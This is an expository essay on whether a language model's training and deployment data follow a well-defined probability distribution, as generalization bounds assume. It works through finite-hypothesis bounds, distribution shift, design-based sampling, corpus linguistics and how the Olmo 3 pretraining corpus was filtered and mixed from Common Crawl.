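# Whether a language model's training distribution is well defined enough for learning-theoretic guarantees

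## What a generalization bound needs from a distribution

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Statistical learning theory has produced such bounds for about half a century. They would be useful for language models because nobody can test a chatbot on everything people will type into it, and a bound could cap its error rate with stated confidence under stated assumptions. The standard proofs assume that a probability distribution exists and that the training data are random draws from it, and they define error on new data as average error over that same distribution. For a language model it is hard to say what that distribution is, and if the assumptions fail, the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

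### Risk and empirical risk

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, introduces the set-up with a newcomer to a Pacific island who must learn to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by colour and softness. The newcomer tastes some, notes the results and forms a rule. The theory assumes that these papayas come from a probability distribution over all the papayas the newcomer might meet. This is called the data-generating distribution and is usually written D. The newcomer does not have to know anything about it.

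A loss scores a single prediction, in the simplest case 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. For a language model, the prediction might be its top guess for the next word. The risk of a model h, written R(h), is its average loss over D, with each possible item weighted by its probability. The empirical risk, R̂(h), is its average loss on the m items in the sample. Anyone with the data can compute the empirical risk, but people want to know the risk, which also depends on items nobody has seen.

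A rule's empirical risk can be far from its risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that stores the label of every papaya in the sample and predicts "not tasty" for any other. Its empirical risk is zero, but on an island where half the papayas are tasty, its risk is one half, the same as random guessing.

To connect the quantities, each item in the sample must come from D, and no item may influence another. Such data are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Even an i.i.d. sample can be unrepresentative by chance. On an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, there is a small chance that every one the newcomer tries is bad. A bound therefore always comes with a failure probability, written δ.

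### The finite-hypothesis bound

One of the simplest bounds is also the starting point for Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. Suppose that training can produce only finitely many models, which is true of anything stored in a computer file of limited size. Before looking at the data, give each possible model h a weight P(h), called its prior, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every model h satisfies

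R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ × √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / (2m) )

Here m is the number of i.i.d. items, Δ is the range of the loss (its largest possible value minus its smallest) and ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality covers all the models at once, so it still holds for whichever one the training procedure picks after seeing the data. Covering them all makes the bound looser, through the term ln 1/P(h).

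A convenient prior uses description length. It assigns weight 2^−b to a model that takes b bits to write down in a code fixed in advance. No description may be a prefix of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1. The term ln 1/P(h) is then b × ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit, so a model that compresses to a short file gets a tight bound, however many parameters it had before compression.

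For a model coded in 1,000 bits, a million i.i.d. samples, a loss between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the bits contribute 693 and the confidence term 3.0, for a total of 696. Dividing by twice the sample size gives 0.000348, and the square root is about 0.019. If the model errs on 10% of the sample, its risk is at most 11.9%, with 95% confidence. The textbook's version of the theorem has slightly looser constants and gives 0.022.

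Most of the 0.019 comes from choosing among models. If somebody had named a single model before seeing any data, the gap would be 0.0012. Cutting the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million raises the gap only from 0.0187 to 0.0188. The gap depends mainly on the ratio of bits to samples, and at one bit per sample it is 0.59. The rule that memorizes papayas needs at least a million bits to store a million labels, so its bound is its training error of 0 plus a gap of at least 0.59, which is above its true risk of one half.

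Wilson (2025) stresses in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that any prior gives a valid bound and that a badly chosen one only makes it loose. The prior must still be independent of the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that otherwise somebody could see the sample and then invent a code that describes a favourite model in three bits.

Three other names come up constantly in this literature:

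- *PAC*, for "probably approximately correct", is the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of successful learning: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error is at most some small ε.
- *VC dimension*, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the richness of a whole class of models by the largest number of points, suitably placed, that the class can label in every possible way.
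- *PAC-Bayes* bounds cover a probability distribution over models in place of a single model, and replace ln 1/P(h) with a measure of how far that distribution has moved from the prior.

All three measure complexity differently from the finite-hypothesis bound, but in their standard forms they use the data-generating distribution in the same way.

### Two jobs for one distribution, and four conditions

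PAC theory is often called "distribution-free" because its guarantees hold for any distribution D. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that the model assumes as little as possible about the settings in which a learner will have to perform, since little may be known about them. The name misleads newcomers because a D must still exist and stay the same throughout.

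D has two roles in the inequality. It generates the sample, and if it didn't, R̂(h) would describe only those m items and give no information about others. It also defines R(h), the average on the left-hand side, which is undefined without a distribution to average over. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe D as serving "to generate the training sample and to determine the risk".

People who cite a bound usually want to know that the model will do about as well next month, on inputs that do not exist yet. The formula doesn't cover future inputs, so the reader has to add the premise that they will also follow D. Servedio gives the example of an animal that learns which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest, where what it learned may be useless even if it learned well.

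A certificate that is meant to cover future use therefore rests on four conditions:

1. A stated population: somebody has said which items D covers and how much weight each kind has.
2. A sampling unit: somebody has said what counts as one draw, whether a token (a word or piece of a word), a document, a prompt or a whole conversation.
3. A random draw: the units in the sample came from that population by chance, independently of each other.
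4. Future inputs that follow the same law.

The papaya example shows how easily each condition can fail. All the papayas on the island and the papayas that reach one market stall are different populations, and a rule can have a low risk over one and a high risk over the other. Ten slices of one papaya are not ten independent draws. A newcomer who takes only the papayas the stallholder picks out has not sampled at random. Next year's crop may be a different variety, in which case this year's sample comes from a different distribution.

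The sampling unit deserves numbers, because it changes the arithmetic directly. Suppose that the million samples in the worked example are tokens, and that they come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Tokens in a document depend heavily on one another. If only the documents are independent draws, then m is 1,000 and the gap grows from 0.019 to 0.59, with the same model and the same text. (Some theorems tolerate dependent tokens, but they need other assumptions about the process that produced them.)

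The conditions also fail in different ways. Without a stated population, the risk is undefined, so a bound on it has no meaning. Without a random draw, the theorem does not apply, though the number it would have given may still happen to be accurate. If only the last condition fails, the bound still holds for the original population, but the model is now used on a different one. This failure is the easiest to overlook because the calculation itself is correct.

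Someone may have drawn the data by a random procedure, such as picking documents from an archive with a random number generator, or an analyst may simply assume that the world behaved like one. Statisticians and philosophers have long disputed whether the world contains a probability distribution that generates data at all. Average loss may also be the wrong quantity to bound for a system whose rare failures could matter most.

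### How far apart two distributions are

Future inputs may not follow D exactly but may still come close. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same item. If 30% of training documents contain computer code and 45% of users' inputs do, the distance between the two sources is at least 0.15, and it is larger if the probabilities of some other event differ by more. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, describe the same quantity as the share of probability one would have to change in one distribution to turn it into the other.

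The distance limits how much a model's risk can rise. Call the new distribution Q. For any loss between 0 and 1,

risk under Q ≤ risk under D + total variation distance between D and Q.

The worst case is a model that does well on everything except the items that Q makes more common. In the worked example, a distance of 0.05 would raise the bound from 11.9% to 16.9%. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a version for classifiers that treats inputs and labels separately, with an extra term for disagreement between the two sources about the correct label. The simple form above needs no such term because its D and Q cover questions and correct answers together. A distance measured on prompts alone could miss a change in what counts as a good answer.

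One way to put a lower bound on the distance is to train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and test it on fresh items. Let a be its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two sources. Then the distance is at least 2a − 1, up to sampling error. A balanced accuracy of 95% gives a lower bound of 0.9, and 50% gives a lower bound of 0, which is uninformative. Michel and Näf account for the sampling error by subtracting a margin that depends on the sample sizes.

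A classifier can miss a real difference between two sources. In an example from Michel and Näf, the second source matches the first except that 1% of its items are replaced by draws from a shifted distribution. They trained a random forest, a common type of classifier, on 10,000 items from each source. With the usual cutoff, it did slightly worse than chance. When they moved the cutoff so that it flagged only the highest-scoring items, it made 75 correct flags and 13 false ones, which is clear evidence of a difference.

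Carrying a certificate from D to Q requires an upper bound on the distance between them, but a classifier can only give a lower bound. If a classifier separates training data from users' inputs well, the distance is large enough to make the inequality useless. At a distance of 0.9, the ceiling in the worked example exceeds 1, which is already the maximum loss. Poor separation doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better classifier might have done better. Ben-David and colleagues state that finite samples from arbitrary distributions do not allow an accurate estimate of this distance. They use a narrower measure, which counts only the differences that a limited class of models could detect and can be estimated from unlabelled samples. Their bound then includes the combined error, on both sources, of the best single model in the class. Anyone using the bound has to assume that this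 error is small or collect labelled data from the new source to check.

A model may still succeed when the distance is large. Ben-David and colleagues mention a spam filter trained on current users' mail and then given to a new user. Every user receives a different mix of mail, but people mostly agree on what spam is, so the filter may work well. When the distance is large, the bound can't guarantee this, but a test on the new user's mail could show whether it does.

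### Four sources of data

A language model receives data from four sources. Pretraining uses by far the most text. In it, the model learns to predict the next token in documents that developers collect, mostly from the web, then filter and mix in proportions they choose. Fine-tuning uses much smaller sets of prompts with good responses, which people write or other models generate, and which developers select. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data. It acts as a policy, a rule that gives probabilities to its next outputs, and generates rollouts, which are complete outputs or episodes from a starting prompt. A person or a program scores the rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, so each update changes the distribution of the next batch. After release, the model receives deployment prompts, the inputs that users and other software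 send. Developers do not choose these, and people change what they ask as they learn what the model can do.

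## Whether data come from a true probability distribution

The theorems assume that a data-generating distribution exists, but statisticians have used the term in at least four senses: a real law that produces the data, an infinite population that the analyst imagines, a way of expressing somebody's beliefs, or a finite collection from which somebody takes a sample. The inequality has the same form in each case, but the risk it bounds means something different, so a reader needs different evidence before trusting the bound on new inputs.

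### A real law, an imagined population or a belief

Some scientists treat the distribution as a fact about the world, even for language. In *Thinking about the brain*, Bialek (2002) contrasts the true probability distribution of sentences with approximations made by counting short runs of words. Noam Chomsky had argued that such counting could never describe English, partly because words can depend on other words arbitrarily far back. Bialek, a physicist, answers that similar approximations fail in physics too, and nobody finds this disturbing. Anyone who had the full distribution could generate texts that no statistical test would tell apart from real ones, including sentences that nobody has used yet. If this is right, a learning-theoretic guarantee for language refers to a well-defined distribution. But Bialek assumes that the distribution exists and asks whether a child or a scientist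 could learn it, so his argument won't persuade somebody who doubts that it exists.

In 1922 the statistician Ronald Fisher made the more modest proposal that the analyst construct a hypothetical infinite population and regard the actual data as a random sample from it. Medical researchers still work this way. *COADVISE*, a paper on the analysis of randomized trials, treats patients as draws from an infinite "super-population" and reserves finite populations for cases such as a policy that applies to the US states. An analyst who invents the population has no way to check that the data came from it. *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* (Koplenig, 2019) quotes the statisticians Richard Berk and David Freedman, who call the procedure essentially circular and ask the analyst to specify the social processes that produced the data and explain why those would amount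 to random sampling.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that objective probabilities exist. He held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, and he replaced the assumption of i.i.d. data with exchangeability, which means that the person's probability for a sequence does not depend on its order.

An urn shows how this differs from independence. It holds one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The draws influence one another, since after a red ball the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Yet the order makes no difference. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of this kind behaves as if someone had first picked an unknown proportion θ and then made independent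 draws with that proportion of red:

P(a given sequence with k reds in n draws) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dμ(θ)

Here μ describes the uncertainty about θ. For the urn, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and with two reds in three draws the integral again gives 1/12. The exact theorem needs an infinite sequence. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball are exchangeable but always differ in colour, which no choice of μ can reproduce. *Sample size determination with a pilot study* therefore recommends treating even a finite population as part of an infinite exchangeable sequence.

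Generalization bounds still hold under this change of meaning. The finite-hypothesis bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution, so someone who is unsure of the distribution must also give it at least that probability. For δ = 0.05, this person must be at least 95% sure, before seeing the sample, that a model's average loss over a long run of future items will stay under the bound. The argument doesn't need a true distribution, but it does need the person to regard past and future items, including next year's prompts, as interchangeable. Someone who expects people to change what they ask does not regard them that way, so the theorem gives that person no reason for confidence.

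### The case against a true distribution

In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024; published at FAccT 2026) argue that machine learning should stop assuming that data about people come from a true probability distribution. They accept the assumption for dice, roulette wheels and random number generators, because the odds for these devices hardly change when somebody learns more about the situation, which makes them look like physical facts. They add that quantum physics doesn't help to extend the idea to people, because nobody has the information or computing power to derive everyday probabilities from it.

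Höltgen and Williamson argue that defining the true distribution as the frequencies in a whole population requires choosing who belongs to that population and over what period. If the task is to predict which people in the United States will commit a crime within a year, a population that covers 10 years and one that covers 20 can give quite different crime rates for people with an uncommon combination of attributes.

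In their credit example, three people among millions of borrowers share a very high income and other favourable attributes, and two of them happened to default. On the survey definition, the true probability of default for such people is 2/3. No sensible lender would want a model to learn that figure, since one or two more borrowers would change it substantially. The surveyed population also has to include both past and future borrowers, because the training data and the later cases are both supposed to come from it. But the borrowers already in the data will not turn up again as new cases, so even a perfect copy of the survey would not be the best guide to the next decision.

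They tested how much the choice of training period matters by predicting people's income from US census data. For each of the four largest states, they trained pairs of models, one on data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017, with the same 2017 records in both. They compared the models' predictions for people surveyed in 2018. With their best-tuned models, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%, and the share was higher for smaller states. Accuracy barely depended on the choice of training period. In a further experiment, models trained only on 2014 data performed worse with each later year.

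The 10% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four-year model also had more data, and models trained on different samples from the same population also disagree about individuals. Höltgen and Williamson cite work in which models with almost equal loss differed by 20 to 40 percentage points on particular people. The accuracy result matters more for a generalization bound, since a bound covers only an average, and here the average hardly changed. The yearly decline is more serious because it violates the assumption that future inputs follow the same distribution.

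### Counting draws instead of assuming probabilities

If no true distribution exists, it may seem odd that learning works at all. Höltgen and Williamson answer with a theorem about finite sets. Take a finite collection of data points, each with a correct label of 0 or 1. Choose l of them for training and leave k aside, where k is at least l. Let h be the VC dimension of the class of models. Among all possible choices of training set, some will be misleading, in the sense that at least one model's error rate on the remaining points differs from its training error by more than ε. The share of misleading choices is less than

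9 × (2l)^h / h! × exp(−ε² l / 4)

The proof adapts Vapnik's. It compares the training set with a second set of l points from the remainder. Whenever a model's error on the whole remainder differs from its training error by more than ε, its error on at least half of the possible second sets differs from its training error by more than ε/2, so it is enough to compare two sets of l points. A class of VC dimension h can label these 2l points in a limited number of ways, which gives the factor (2l)^h / h!. For each labelling, few of the ways to split the 2l points in half produce a large gap, which gives the exponential.

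With 100,000 training points and a VC dimension of 10, that of a linear rule with nine features, the factor in front of the exponential is about 2.5 × 10^47. At a gap of 0.05, the exponential is exp(−62.5), or about 7 × 10^−28, so the bound is roughly 2 × 10^20. This is vacuous, because a share cannot exceed 1. At a gap of 0.1, the exponential is exp(−250) and the bound is about 7 × 10^−62. It falls so quickly because the exponent grows with the square of the gap. The bound reaches 5% at a gap of about 0.067.

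The formula counts subsets and contains no probabilities, so the error on its left-hand side is the error on actual points that somebody could check. It covers only those points, and the labels of items outside the collection could be anything without changing the calculation.

A second gap is that even if misleading choices are a tiny share of the total, the actual training set could be one of them. There are more than 10^60,000 ways to choose 100,000 points out of 200,000. Even a share of 7 × 10^−62 allows more than 10^60,000 misleading choices, and training on the earlier half to predict the later half could be one of them. We can conclude that the actual training set is probably fine only if someone picked it at random or if we believe that all choices were equally likely. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that equal probability is an additional assumption and identify it with a form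 of exchangeability.

Adding future points to the collection doesn't solve the problem. Training data can only come from the past, so the training set could not be a random draw from the whole collection. Leaving the future points out makes a random draw possible, but then the theorem does not cover them.

### Design-based and model-based guarantees

Survey statisticians classify guarantees by where the randomness comes from. In a design-based guarantee, the values in the population are fixed, and the only randomness comes from the sampling that was actually carried out. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* gives the example of animals whose test results are fixed but unknown until a vet samples them. Jerzy Neyman laid the foundations for this approach in 1934, and *Bayesian Analysis of Finite Populations under Simple Random Sampling* notes that it makes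 no assumption about how the values are distributed.

In a model-based guarantee, the analyst assumes a probability model for the values themselves. Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, describes estimating a population's average as predicting the values that nobody sampled. Even familiar terms such as "population variance" have different definitions in the design-based and model-based approaches, as O'Neill (2024) shows in *Unifying Design-Based and Model-Based Sampling Theory*.

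For a language model, a design-based guarantee is easy to get. Suppose that a developer has a fixed corpus of 10 million documents and a finished model that either passes or fails on each one. The developer draws 10,000 documents uniformly at random and counts the failures. Hoeffding's inequality, the same tool that produces the finite-hypothesis bound, gives a margin of

√( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.014

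With 95% confidence, the failure rate in the random sample is within about 1.4 percentage points of the rate in the whole corpus. The margin would be the same for a corpus of 10 billion documents, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the documents, whether they copy one another or how they got into the corpus. The guarantee covers only that corpus, not documents written later. Lotfi and colleagues use this kind of random sampling to estimate a language model's empirical risk without running it on all its training data.

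Survey textbooks usually give a narrower interval, the sample average plus or minus 1.96 × s × √(1/n − 1/N), where s is the sample standard deviation, n the sample size and N the population size. At a failure rate of 10%, its margin would be about 0.6 percentage points. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* warns that this interval rests on a large-sample approximation and performs very poorly for small samples when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. The interval can also be wrong in large samples when failures are rare. If the 10,000 sampled documents contain no failures, s is 0 and the interval has zero width, yet a corpus with 1,000 failures among its 10 million documents would produce such a sample 37% of the time. Hoeffding's margin remains valid in this case.

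The design-based approach also changes what independence means. In *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, Brus explains that we cannot say whether two soil measurements taken 20 centimetres apart are correlated without specifying a random process, though most students say they are when asked. If a surveyor picks locations at random from one field, the measurements are independent, even though neighbouring patches of soil resemble each other. If the locations are fixed and a model generates many imaginary fields, measurements at nearby points are correlated.

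Ten thousand tokens from random positions in a corpus are very nearly independent draws from that corpus, but consecutive tokens are dependent, and an analyst who treats them as evidence about a wider process has to model that dependence. Brus gives the effective sample size as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of items and ρ is the average correlation between them. A thousand tokens with an average correlation of only 0.01 give as much information about the process's average as 91 independent ones.

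Biased selection can distort predictions even when the model is good. Brus simulated a field, took most samples where values were high, as a surveyor looking for pollution might, and predicted the rest with a standard method that is unbiased under its model. The predictions were too high by 0.48 on average, on a field simulated with a mean of 10. The method's guarantee refers to an average over all the fields that the model could generate, but the surveyor has only one field. Brus's computer picked the points at random with known probabilities, so design-based theory could correct for the excess of high values. It can't do that for a surveyor who picks the spots by judgement, because there was no random draw. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas* points out that analysts can always treat such a sample as if it were random by assuming a model of how items got into it. The result then depends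 on how good that model is.

### Whether a corpus is a sample of a language

Linguists who study large collections of text debated these questions long before chatbots existed. *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (Kilgarriff, 2005) randomly split the 820 texts of at least 20,000 words in the written part of the British National Corpus into two halves and compared how often each word occurred in them. If the words had fallen into the halves independently, a standard measure of discrepancy would have averaged about 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 even for the rarest group. The counts of the most common words thus varied about 37 times as much as those of independent words would, as if the corpus were 37 times smaller.

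Kilgarriff concluded that tests which assume words are chosen at random will always find "significant" differences if the corpus is large enough, because people choose their words for a purpose. Koplenig objects that a statistical test requires only that the researcher choose the sample at random, not that writers choose words at random. Kilgarriff's two corpora are consistent with both points, since whole texts were assigned to them at random and the discrepancies appeared when the analysis treated single words as the units.

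*How Random is a Corpus?* (Evert, 2006) tries to explain where the randomness in a corpus comes from. It compares compiling a corpus to picking a book at random from a gigantic library that holds everything in a language, where each book is a fragment that could serve as a corpus. Evert conceded that corpora don't quite fit this picture, because nobody collects a million words by taking one word from each of a million books.

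Koplenig takes the library literally to show that nobody could build it. Most speech goes unrecorded, and people talk differently when they know they are being recorded. It isn't clear whether to count a news agency's story once or once for every newspaper that prints it, or a bestseller once or once per copy. Nobody knows how large the library's sections are either. About 10% of the British National Corpus is speech, and Evert estimated from the whole corpus that English has 11.2 passives per 1,000 words, with 12.1 in writing and 4.2 in speech. Evert thought it quite likely that English is really about 90% speech, which would make the overall figure about 5.0. Koplenig advises linguists to give up significance tests about languages, but accepts them when someone draws a random subsample from a fixed corpus and generalizes only to that corpus.

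Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, defend an idea close to Evert's library. Their "ideal corpus" contains all the words and sentences that people have used up to a given time. It is finite, so it determines the probability of any sentence in it, and an ideal machine could compute that probability without assuming i.i.d. data. They call the i.i.d. assumption circular when the goal is to learn a true probability, because it assumes that this probability is the same in every situation sampled, and the learner doesn't yet know its value.

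The ideal corpus gives the risk a definite population but leaves three difficulties. First, Kim and Kang acknowledge that their theorem does not cover sentences nobody has used, which language models handle all the time. Second, they define the corpus for a group of speakers and an interval of time, so somebody has to choose both, as Höltgen and Williamson would expect. Third, real training data are not a random sample of the ideal corpus. Kim and Kang accept this and suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that the amount of data makes up for it.

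### When the idealisation is harmless

The usual reply is that a data-generating distribution is an idealisation, like a frictionless surface, and that science could not do without such idealisations. Kilgarriff partly agreed, arguing that randomness assumptions about language are always false but often useful, and that they cause trouble when people forget they are false. Höltgen and Williamson object that assuming a stable distribution by default makes it too easy to skip asking whether a particular system is stable. Their example of the harm is Austria's public employment service, which used a statistical model to help allocate job training. The service answered critics by claiming that the model followed people's real chances on the labour market as closely as possible, which made the designers' choices look like measurements.

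Assuming a true distribution is sometimes harmless. When a developer draws test documents at random from a fixed corpus, "the distribution" refers to the sampling procedure the developer used. The assumption also does little harm when any reasonable choice of population would give nearly the same risk, as with the accuracy of the income models under different training years.

The choice of population matters when a model's error rates differ widely between types of text. Suppose that a model errs on 4% of written documents and 20% of transcribed speech. The risk is 5.6% if the population is 90% writing and 18.4% if it is 90% speech. A certificate for either mixture can be valid, but no amount of data from the first would reveal the second figure unless someone measured errors on speech separately. If the model erred on 5% of transcribed speech instead, the two risks would be 4.1% and 4.9%,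 and the choice of mixture would matter little. The difference in risk is the change in the weights multiplied by the difference in error rates, so a developer who reports error rates by type of text lets readers calculate the risk for their own mixture.

Höltgen and Williamson note that not all of their arguments carry over to language, and that many languages may be stable enough to make the assumption of a true distribution benign, though they mention the treatment of dialects as a pitfall. Such stability is most plausible for grammar and common vocabulary, which change slowly, and less plausible for the mix of subjects people write about or the answers to their questions. For example, the right answer to a question about who holds an office can change overnight without any change in the English language.

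## How a web-scale pretraining corpus is built, and what it samples

Before training a language model, developers have to settle many questions about their data that linguists can leave open, such as whether a news agency's story counts once or once for every newspaper that prints it. Few developers publish their choices in full. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and the selection code for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the corpus.

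### How Common Crawl chooses pages

About three-quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and now runs a crawl roughly once a month. The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). About a third of the page addresses were new to the archive.

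Common Crawl's crawler works from a database of web addresses, which its engineer Sebastian Nagel described in a reply to the mailing-list thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Thrush, 2022). New addresses come from earlier crawls, from a small side crawl just before the main one, and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that some sites publish. The database limits how many addresses it takes from each site, based on the site's harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from other sites. Ranking signals and a random factor then determine which addresses go in.

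The software next chooses which addresses to fetch. It gives each one a score that starts from the page's rank, rises slightly for each day since the last visit, and falls for each day since the crawler last came across the address. Past errors also lower the score. The software skips addresses below a threshold and takes the rest in order of score until a site reaches its limit. Nagel called this step "strictly speaking deterministic".

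Chance therefore plays some part in a crawl, but outsiders can't work out how likely a given page was to be included, because Common Crawl does not publish the database, as Nagel told Stegrell (2023, *Mixture of questions*). Design-based theory needs those probabilities to correct for the crawler's preferences. Even with them, it can't account for pages that had no chance of selection, such as those behind a login.

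A 2024 Mozilla Foundation report concluded that Common Crawl is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it. However, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that a random sample of a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl had a mix of languages and subjects similar to that of the million most visited websites, apart from less adult content and more German. Two collections with similar mixes can still contain very different sites.

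Common Crawl (2026) summarises a paper by its engineers Michael Paris, Hande Celikkanat and Luca Foppiano that compares the archive with a uniform urn model. In this model, every item has the same chance of appearing in a crawl and the same chance of surviving until the next one. Both chances can be estimated from the overlap between two crawls, or from how quickly the number of distinct items grows over a series of crawls. The two methods should agree if the urn is uniform, but they disagreed for Common Crawl's domains between 2020 and 2025. Adding a core of domains that persist from crawl to crawl largely reconciled the estimates, though a leftover discrepancy indicated that the domains outside the core also differ from one another. A learning-theoretic bound that treated the archive as a uniform sample of the web's domains would therefore rest on an assumption that these results contradict.

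### From 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion

Olmo 3's web text starts with 104 of these crawls, which run through the end of 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents. A program extracts the readable text from the HTML. Ettinger and colleagues then applied filters, most of them taken from an earlier open dataset called DCLM. They removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, documents with too many symbols or too much internal repetition, and documents that a classifier did not identify as English. This cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. The filters involve no randomness, so anyone who applied them to the same crawls would get the same documents.

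Next they deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents, and then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. From each group of near-copies they kept the one with the latest crawl date. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across documents, such as headers and footers, which left 9.7 billion documents, or 3.8% of the original number.

Removing duplicates saves training time, but it also means that the corpus can't be a set of independent draws from the crawl, because whether a document stays depends on which other documents are there. The news agency's story now counts once, however many newspapers printed it. Two-thirds of the filtered documents were surplus exact copies, so independent draws would often repeat the same text, while the finished pool has no exact copies.

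The team then sorted the documents into 24 topics and gave each document a quality score. The scores came from a classifier trained on examples of good text and ordinary web text. The good examples were instruction data, explanations written for Reddit, and two collections of chatbot conversations. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a clear explanation or a chatbot conversation. Within each topic, the team ranked the documents by score and divided them into 20 equal tiers, which gave 480 buckets. They could then choose how much of each bucket to use.

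The institute collected academic papers separately. Its own crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and gathered 238 million PDF files. Google's Gemma 3 language models then flagged files that contained personal information and classified them by document type, and the team wrote rules that used these labels to remove files such as bank statements. These rules and other filters left 108 million files.

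### Choosing the mixture by test scores

After filtering, the team had a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, from which they made a training mix of 5.93 trillion whose proportions differ from the pool's. The table's last column divides the tokens used in training by the tokens available, so a figure above 1 means the team trained the model on the same text more than once.

| Source | Tokens in pool | Share of pool | Share of mix | Tokens used per token available |
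|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Going from the pool to the mix lowers the share of tokens from ordinary web pages by about 11 percentage points. If each token is labeled with its source, the total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least about 0.11, even without counting changes in topic or quality within each source.

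Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, explain the method behind the weights, which they developed for Olmo 3. They train many small models, each on a different mixture. Here chance does come in, because a random number generator picks the mixtures, usually near the pool's natural proportions. It picks recipes to try out, though, and has no bearing on whether the text represents the web. The researchers test every small model on a set of tasks and measure its loss on the correct answers. For each task i they fit a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture p, and then they look for the mixture that minimises

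(1/n) Σ f̂ᵢ(p) + λ × KL(p ‖ p₀), subject to pⱼ ≤ k × Nⱼ / R

Here n is the number of tasks and f̂ᵢ(p) is the predicted loss on task i. The second term penalizes departures from the natural proportions p₀. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The constraint limits repetition. Nⱼ is the number of tokens available from source j, R is the number of tokens training needs, and k is the number of times a source may repeat.

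The constraint can determine a source's weight. Olmo 3's 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages could make up at most 2.3% of a 5.93-trillion-token mix at k = 4, and at most 4.0% at k = 7. Their final share was 2.6%. Chen and colleagues found that as they relaxed the limit, the weight on software development rose steadily and the weight on literature fell. Literature had a larger share under a tight limit probably because there wasn't enough of the more useful text.

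The weights also depend on which tests the developer cares about. When Ettinger and colleagues swapped in test suites that emphasised question answering, mathematics or code, the procedure gave different mixtures, each of which favoured its own target. With their usual suite, it greatly increased the share of science and software pages. Models with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss on 41 of 54 tasks when trained on the optimised mix of topics than when trained on the natural one. The procedure is designed to raise test scores, not to estimate how often people write code or read about mathematics.

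The weights may also not be the best ones for the final model. The small models had 30 million parameters, and their ranking of mixtures had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from models with 1 billion, but Olmo 3's larger model has 32 billion.

Weights also have to change when the data do. Chen and colleagues report that they repeatedly added, removed, split and revised datasets during development. To avoid repeating the whole search each time, they freeze the ratios among the sources that haven't changed and search only over the rest. In a test with five updates that ended with 64 sources, this took 74% fewer small-model runs than starting again each time. The final model scored 11.6% better than one trained on the natural proportions, 95% of the gain from a full search.

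Olmo 3's mixture weights came from three such rounds. The team first weighted the web topics using DCLM, because their own web collection wasn't ready, and expected the preferences to carry over. They then balanced the programming languages with the share of code held at 25%, and finally added the topics of the PDFs, which they had finished much later than the other sources. Each round kept the earlier results fixed, so a different order might have produced a different mixture.

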